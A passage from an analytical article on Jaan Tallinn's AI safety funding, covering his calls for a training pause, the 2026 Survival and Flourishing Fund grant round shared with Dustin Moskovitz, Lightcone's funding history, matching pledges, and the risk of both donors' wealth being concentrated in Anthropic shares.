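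Tallinn also campaigns under his own name. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In 2025 he supported the institute's statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public strongly supports it, so it could be permanent.

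Tallinn went further in a BBC interview with Laura Kuenssberg on 6 December 2026. Dina reported that he expects "extinction in the next few years" if people do not keep AI under control. His reason was that AI now helps to build more AI, which makes its abilities grow exponentially. He wanted to stop this process with a moratorium on training, but said that existing models could stay in use. Some coverage, such as *Who'll Fight for Us Fleshbags in a World of Super-Powerful AI?* (Methven, 2026), made the warning sound more certain than it was by quoting the extinction forecast without its condition.

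Jonathan Reynolds, the UK business secretary, appeared on the same programme and rejected a British law to slow or regulate the most advanced AI. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports his reasons. Reynolds feared that Britain would lose access to the best models, and thought that legally requiring independent testing before release would be counter-productive. He also said much of the race came down to competition between the US and China. Officials worried more narrowly that the government's AI Security Institute might lose its early access to American models if there were a new regulator.

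Reynolds was blunter elsewhere that day. According to Methven, he told the radio station LBC that he didn't think a pause was possible, partly because the leading companies are American, and on Sky he called the concerns "hyperbolic". Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reported Reynolds's view that domestic legislation cannot slow advanced AI.

Much of this reply is about Britain acting alone, which would do little for Tallinn's purpose. A moratorium has to bind the companies that train the largest models, so it depends mainly on the American and Chinese governments. Reynolds is right that a British law could not stop American training runs. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, which also seems right. The real disagreement is over whether companies would accept those terms or withhold their models,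 and that depends on how much they value the British market.

### A prize for inspections

Tallinn's other route, the SFC prize for inspections between AI companies, avoids legislation. Staff from rival companies would carry out the inspections because they are among the few people with the skills to check a frontier model. An independent supervisor would oversee them, since rivals have reasons to look for trade secrets or exaggerate each other's faults.

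The prize reaches its maximum of $20 million only if other funders contribute $10 million, the most that Tallinn will match. Even then it is too small to change the plans of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It makes more sense as a reward for the negotiators, and SFC pays it only if they succeed. A voluntary scheme is also weak because a company can leave when an inspection might delay an important release. The scheme could still help later legislation by showing that inspectors can examine a model without exposing its secrets.

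### Political objections

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that favour it over smaller competitors. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, has traced hundreds of millions of dollars from a few donors, including Tallinn and Moskovitz, to groups that warn of extinction. Weiss-Blatt argues that these donors' money largely created what looks like a broad movement.

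The second charge is partly true. When the same donors pay for the polling, the think tank and the protest, a legislator who hears from all three may overestimate how many independent people agree. SFF does publish its grantees and amounts, so the shared funding can be traced. The $17 million over three years is also modest by the standards of American politics. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by AI investors and executives, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. This comparison shows that Tallinn's side is not the only one with private influence, but it does not refute the objection to such influence.

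Tallinn's Anthropic shares are a reason to look more closely at Sacks's charge. A moratorium that leaves current models on sale would protect today's leading companies, including Anthropic, from new competitors. But it would also block the future models that investors are paying for, so it would probably lower the value of Tallinn's stake. Liability laws would also cost Anthropic money. Licensing rules are more open to suspicion, since a large company can absorb compliance costs more easily than a small one.

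Other critics think the warnings serve the industry. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that executives talk about hypothetical catastrophes to draw attention away from present harms, and notes that none of the executives who called for the 2023 moratorium abided by it. That they didn't stop is weak evidence of bad faith, because the letter asked everyone to stop together. A company that stopped alone would have fallen behind without slowing the others, much as Reynolds fears Britain would.

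Campaigning might also turn AI safety into a partisan issue, with one party opposing it because the other supports it. SFF's grants to conservative groups reduce that danger somewhat by giving Republicans sources they may already trust, but the grants could also backfire if opponents present those groups as fronts for the same donors. PauseAI's protests make a demand that most politicians consider impossible, which may lead them to dismiss milder demands but may equally make those look reasonable. The grants provide little evidence either way.

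Tallinn now publicly calls for a halt to AI training and funds the best-known group campaigning for one, so critics who find his published priorities too soft have less reason to object than in 2025. But his grants have changed less than his statements. PauseAI Global and its German branch together received about 2% of the 2026 round.

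## Whether Tallinn's money makes the field less dependent

Diversifying AI safety funding can mean four things: having more donors, so that a group rejected by one can apply to another; having more people choose the grants, so that one person's blind spots matter less; funding a wider range of organisations; or having donors whose fortunes don't all fall at once. Tallinn's money has done most to widen the range of people who choose grants and the range of organisations that get them. It has done little to spread the financial risk, because Tallinn and Moskovitz both own large early stakes in Anthropic.

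### A second donor beside a much larger one

Tallinn can replace Coefficient Giving only for fairly small organisations. In 2026 Coefficient Giving made a $160 million grant to the research group Resolution, two and a half times the size of SFF's Main Round. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a breach involving OpenAI's AI agents, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That grant alone is larger than Tallinn's part of the Main Round.

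If Coefficient Giving dropped either group, Tallinn would have to give far more than he does now to replace the lost funding. But the median grant in the Main Round was about $330,000, and an organisation that needs a few hundred thousand dollars a year could survive on his money alone.

The Resolution grant also equals nearly half of the $336 million that, according to the Longterm Wiki, Coefficient Giving has spent on AI safety since 2014. That total is probably out of date, and the gap between the two funders is probably wider than these figures show.

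### Two Funders in one round

Tallinn was the only Funder when the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) opened applications for the 2026 Main Round. Moskovitz had joined him by the time SFF announced the total of $63.64 million, which was more than twice the top of its estimate. The grant list gives the two donors' amounts in the same order as their names, so readers can add up each donor's share.

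| | Tallinn | Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|
| Outright grants | $25.1 million | $29.0 million |
| Matching Pledges | $9.0 million | $0 |
| Total | $34.1 million | $29.0 million |
| Grants funded alone | 45 | 0 |
| Grants funded together | 70 | 70 |

The listed grants add up to $63.1 million, about $500,000 less than the announced total. Moskovitz gave more money outright, and Tallinn's total is larger only because of his Matching Pledges.

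Tallinn's $34.1 million is almost the same as the $34.3 million of the 2025 round, when he was the only Funder. Moskovitz's money therefore seems to have added to Tallinn's rather than replaced it. But Anthropic's value rose steeply between the two rounds, so Tallinn might have given more if he had been the only Funder again.

Moskovitz does not appear to have explained publicly why he joined. SFF lists him under his own name, not as Coefficient Giving, so his and his wife's wealth now reaches the field through two channels with different advisers. An organisation that Coefficient Giving's staff reject has a second chance at that wealth through SFF. But if Moskovitz lost interest in AI safety, both channels would shrink.

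### More judges and more organisations

Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world decide where AI safety money goes, and that together they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. SFF's dozen Recommenders and forty or so Speculators are a large addition to a group that small, even though most of them do this work part-time and many know one another.

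The Recommenders' independence is limited because each Funder decides how much to defer to each of them. Grants can differ greatly between Funders, as Tallinn's and Moskovitz's did in the same 2026 round. Tallinn gave $2.73 million to Oath Technologies, a project hosted by the nonprofit Convergent Research, while Moskovitz gave it $243,000. Dovetail, a small research group, got $19,000 from Tallinn and $1 million from Moskovitz.

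That difference is useful to grantees, since a group that does badly with one Funder may do well with the other. It also means that a grant funded by both can come almost entirely from one. The 70 shared grants account for $48.1 million, about three-quarters of the money. In 16 of them, one donor supplied more than 90%. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, received $3,000 from Moskovitz and up to $1.08 million from Tallinn. Only 36 of the 70 received at least a quarter of their money from each donor. Those 36 are just under a third of the 115 grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for the round.

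The 45 grants from Tallinn alone total $15.0 million. They include up to $2.2 million for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and $1.3 million for the AI Futures Project. Moskovitz's arrival did not directly benefit these groups, although some may get money from Coefficient Giving. Tallinn has also paid for advocacy and other work that Moskovitz's foundation avoided, so his money has widened the range of grantees and added to what existing ones receive.

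### How Lightcone lost a donor and got him back

Lightcone Infrastructure has been open about who funds it, so its accounts show how much a second donor helps when the largest one leaves. According to Habryka's 2024 appeal, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone had relied on three big funders: Open Philanthropy, SFF and the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Lightcone returned around half of its FTX money and spent another 15% of it on legal fees.

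Then Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, stopped accepting Open Philanthropy's recommendations to fund Lightcone. The causes that Good Ventures was leaving made up less than 5% of its yearly grant-making through Open Philanthropy, but Lightcone lost a main funder.

Moskovitz objected to norms among rationalists, the community around LessWrong, because he thought those norms made room for things he did not want to support. He wrote in a forum comment that he could not choose the norms of the wider effective altruism community, but "I can control whether I fuel it". He also said that many people at Open Philanthropy disagreed with him.

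In the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka argued that a project now had to be *obviously* safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because the staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided, but Moskovitz agrees with Habryka that he overrode staff who would have chosen differently. Having many expert judges did not protect Lightcone, because they all advised the same donor.

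SFF kept funding Lightcone but could give less, partly because about half of the Recommenders usually had to recuse themselves as friends of Lightcone's staff. Tallinn and SFC had also provided $1.7 million for Lightcone's settlement with the FTX estate, as an advance on future donations. Tallinn would pay only half of what SFF recommended for Lightcone until he had recovered $1.29 million of the advance. By the appeal's very rough arithmetic, Lightcone was left with a sixth of its earlier funding, because two of its three funders had gone and half of the third's money went towards the advance.

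Lightcone shrank from about $8 million a year to $3 million. Individual donors covered part of the gap, including the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who gave $1 million each in 2023. Tallinn had also lent Lightcone roughly $20 million through a mortgage on Lighthaven, its conference campus in Berkeley, at $1 million a year in interest. He had become its main creditor as well as its last large donor, which left Lightcone uncomfortably dependent on one person.

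At the end of 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure said it needed about $2 million to carry on for another year and would probably close if it raised less than $1.4 million. The donation page for its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155.

In the 2026 Main Round, Moskovitz gave Lightcone $3.011 million, his largest grant in the round and more than Lightcone had said it needed for the whole year. Tallinn added $178,000 and a Matching Pledge of $493,000. Moskovitz's grant was 82% of the total if the pledge is counted in full.

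Tallinn's support, together with many smaller gifts, probably kept Lightcone open until Moskovitz resumed funding it. That is a strong argument for having a second large donor. But Lightcone did not become independent in the meantime, and its biggest grant now comes from Moskovitz, whose earlier withdrawal nearly closed it.

### Paying grantees to find other donors

In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund began making some of its recommendations as Matching Pledges, which are intended to bring in other donors and make grantees more independent.

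Suppose Tallinn pledges up to $200,000 at 2-to-1, meaning he pays two dollars for every dollar the grantee raises from others. A grantee that raises $100,000 receives the full $200,000 and has $300,000 in all. If it raises $40,000, it receives $80,000 and has $120,000. In both cases, two-thirds of the money comes from Tallinn.

A higher matching rate gives other donors more reason to contribute, but it also leaves the grantee more reliant on Tallinn. Lightcone applied in 2025 with a rate of 25 cents per dollar, but repaying its advance cut that to 12.5 cents. To collect the full $325,000, it had to raise $2.6 million, so outside donors would have supplied 89% of the combined sum. The $1,457,155 shown on its donation page would have earned it about $182,000. A match that small probably didn't change many donors' minds, although it may have encouraged some who were already inclined to give.

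The 2026 pledges total $9.0 million across 39 grants, about a quarter of Tallinn's part of the round. If every pledge had a 2-to-1 rate, grantees would have to raise $4.5 million from other donors to collect it all. At Lightcone's original rate, they would have to raise $36 million. The programme's effect on the field therefore depends heavily on the matching rates, which vary from grant to grant. The largest pledge, $1.426 million, went to METR and makes up 65% of its grant. METR is well known and can probably find the matching money, but a small group abroad may not be able to.

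The source of the outside money also matters. Twenty-two of the 39 pledges went to grantees that Moskovitz funded in the same round. If his grants counted as outside donations, many of these groups could collect the pledged money without finding new donors. If a donor moves a gift from one safety group to another because of a match, the second group becomes less dependent at the first group's expense. The programme would help the field most if it drew in people who had not been giving to AI safety, but one cannot tell from the amounts pledged whether it does.

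### Two fortunes in one company

*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Anthropic listed at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Estimates of Moskovitz's stake are much rougher than the $18.3 billion figure for Tallinn's. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* puts Moskovitz's at 0.8% to 2.5% of the company, which would be worth $12 billion to $37.5 billion at that valuation if later share issues had not diluted it.

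Some of that stake already belongs to charity. According to the same wiki, Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million portion into a nonprofit vehicle in November 2025. Bass (2026), a hostile critic of Anthropic, says the Good Ventures Foundation's Anthropic stock has grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion and makes up most of the foundation's portfolio. Neither source is strong, but if they are roughly right, a fall in Anthropic's shares would reduce the money already set aside for giving as well as Moskovitz's private wealth.

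To see why this matters, suppose each donor gives away 1% of the value of his Anthropic stake every year, using the low estimate for Moskovitz's stake. The table compares their giving after an 80% fall in Anthropic's shares with their giving if Moskovitz's money were instead in something unrelated that kept its value. Amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

| | Before | Only Tallinn's holding falls | Both holdings fall |
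|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | 183 | 37 | 37 |
| Moskovitz | 120 | 120 | 24 |
| Total | 303 | 157 | 61 |
| Drop in total | | 48% | 80% |

A second donor reduces the fall in giving if the two fortunes are unrelated, but offers no protection if both are in Anthropic. Actual giving by Tallinn and Moskovitz would fall less sharply, because both have other assets and neither follows such a rule. Moskovitz also made money from Facebook and the software company Asana, but those shares could fall in the same sell-off, and the value of Tallinn's cryptocurrency also swings widely.

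Tallinn's current giving looks safer than the table suggests. If Anthropic's shares fell 80%, his would still be worth about $3.7 billion, more than 100 times his part of the 2026 Main Round, and he could continue giving at that level for decades. But the expansion that many people now expect would not happen, and the organisations most at risk would be those that had hired staff and signed leases in anticipation of it.

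Austin Chen, a co-founder of the charitable funding platform Manifund, raised this problem before a strategy meeting in October 2026. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, he asked how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading laboratories were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years (Chen, 2026). He suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were heavily exposed. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude and would have guessed higher.

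Another commenter replied that it might not matter, because funding may be much less useful if AI companies crash. This is the other half of Tallinn's argument that his shares are a hedge. If the shares collapse because AI has stalled, the danger is further away and there is more time to raise money again.

The reply doesn't work for every kind of crash. Chen gave the example of a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a competitor's system. Anthropic's shares could also collapse because a rival overtook it or a court held it liable for some disaster. In each case, the field's two largest donors could lose much of their money while AI kept advancing and safety work was needed as much as before. Tallinn's own proposal for a moratorium is a middle case, because the shares would probably fall just when there was more time for research that needed funding.

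Now that the shares trade publicly, the remedy is fairly simple. Both donors can in time sell some of their stock and hold the proceeds in other assets. They would give up part of the gain if Anthropic's shares kept rising, but grantees could plan on the money.

Bass sees a different danger. He argues that METR cannot judge Anthropic's models independently because the organisations that fund it grow richer as Anthropic does, and he describes METR as on Anthropic's payroll. That goes too far, since a donor who owns shares is not the company. The incentive is real, but there is good evidence that it does not always stop grantees from criticising Anthropic. The day before Anthropic's listing, the Center for AI Safety led a public statement, which has more than 1,000 signatories, attacking the company's risk-taking. Tallinn had granted the Center $135,000 outright and pledged another $357,000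 that year.

### Money from the AI listings

New donors could affect the field's dependence on a few funders more than either man has. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, expects a lot of new money from people who can sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic promised to match its early employees' charitable gifts three to one, so some of its staff have large sums set aside for giving. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, is another possible source.

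Forecasts of the amount vary widely. Hazell expected AI safety grants to pass $1 billion a year soon and perhaps reach several billion. Stan puts the next wave at $40 billion a year, which makes sense only if most of it goes to other causes. If grants reached $1 billion a year and Tallinn kept giving about $50 million, as he did in 2024, his share would be 5%. He might easily fall behind the OpenAI Foundation or a group of Anthropic employees acting together. To remain the second-largest funder, he would probably have to give away much more of his new fortune each year.

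The first round of Lightcone's new platform still depends heavily on existing donors. In July 2026, *Lightcone Commons* put the expected funding for the round at $15 million to $25 million. It tentatively listed $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others gave $10 million, and about $5 million from Moskovitz. Those two sums alone would reach about the bottom of the expected range. Moskovitz's money would also meet about half of Tallinn's condition, leaving about $5 million to come from other donors. The condition is a sensible way to attract new donors, since each dollar they give helps release Tallinn's money until the condition is met.

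Staff donors would bring new judgement, and some know the technology better than any current Recommender. But much of their wealth is in the same shares as Tallinn's and Moskovitz's, and the OpenAI Foundation depends on shares in a competitor, which could fall for many of the same reasons. Staff donors may also hesitate to fund critics of their employer.

Funds that collect from the general public have neither problem, but they are tiny. The Emerging Challenges Fund, which the philanthropic adviser Longview runs for AI and other catastrophic risks, raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025. Tallinn's part of one Main Round was more than twenty times as large.
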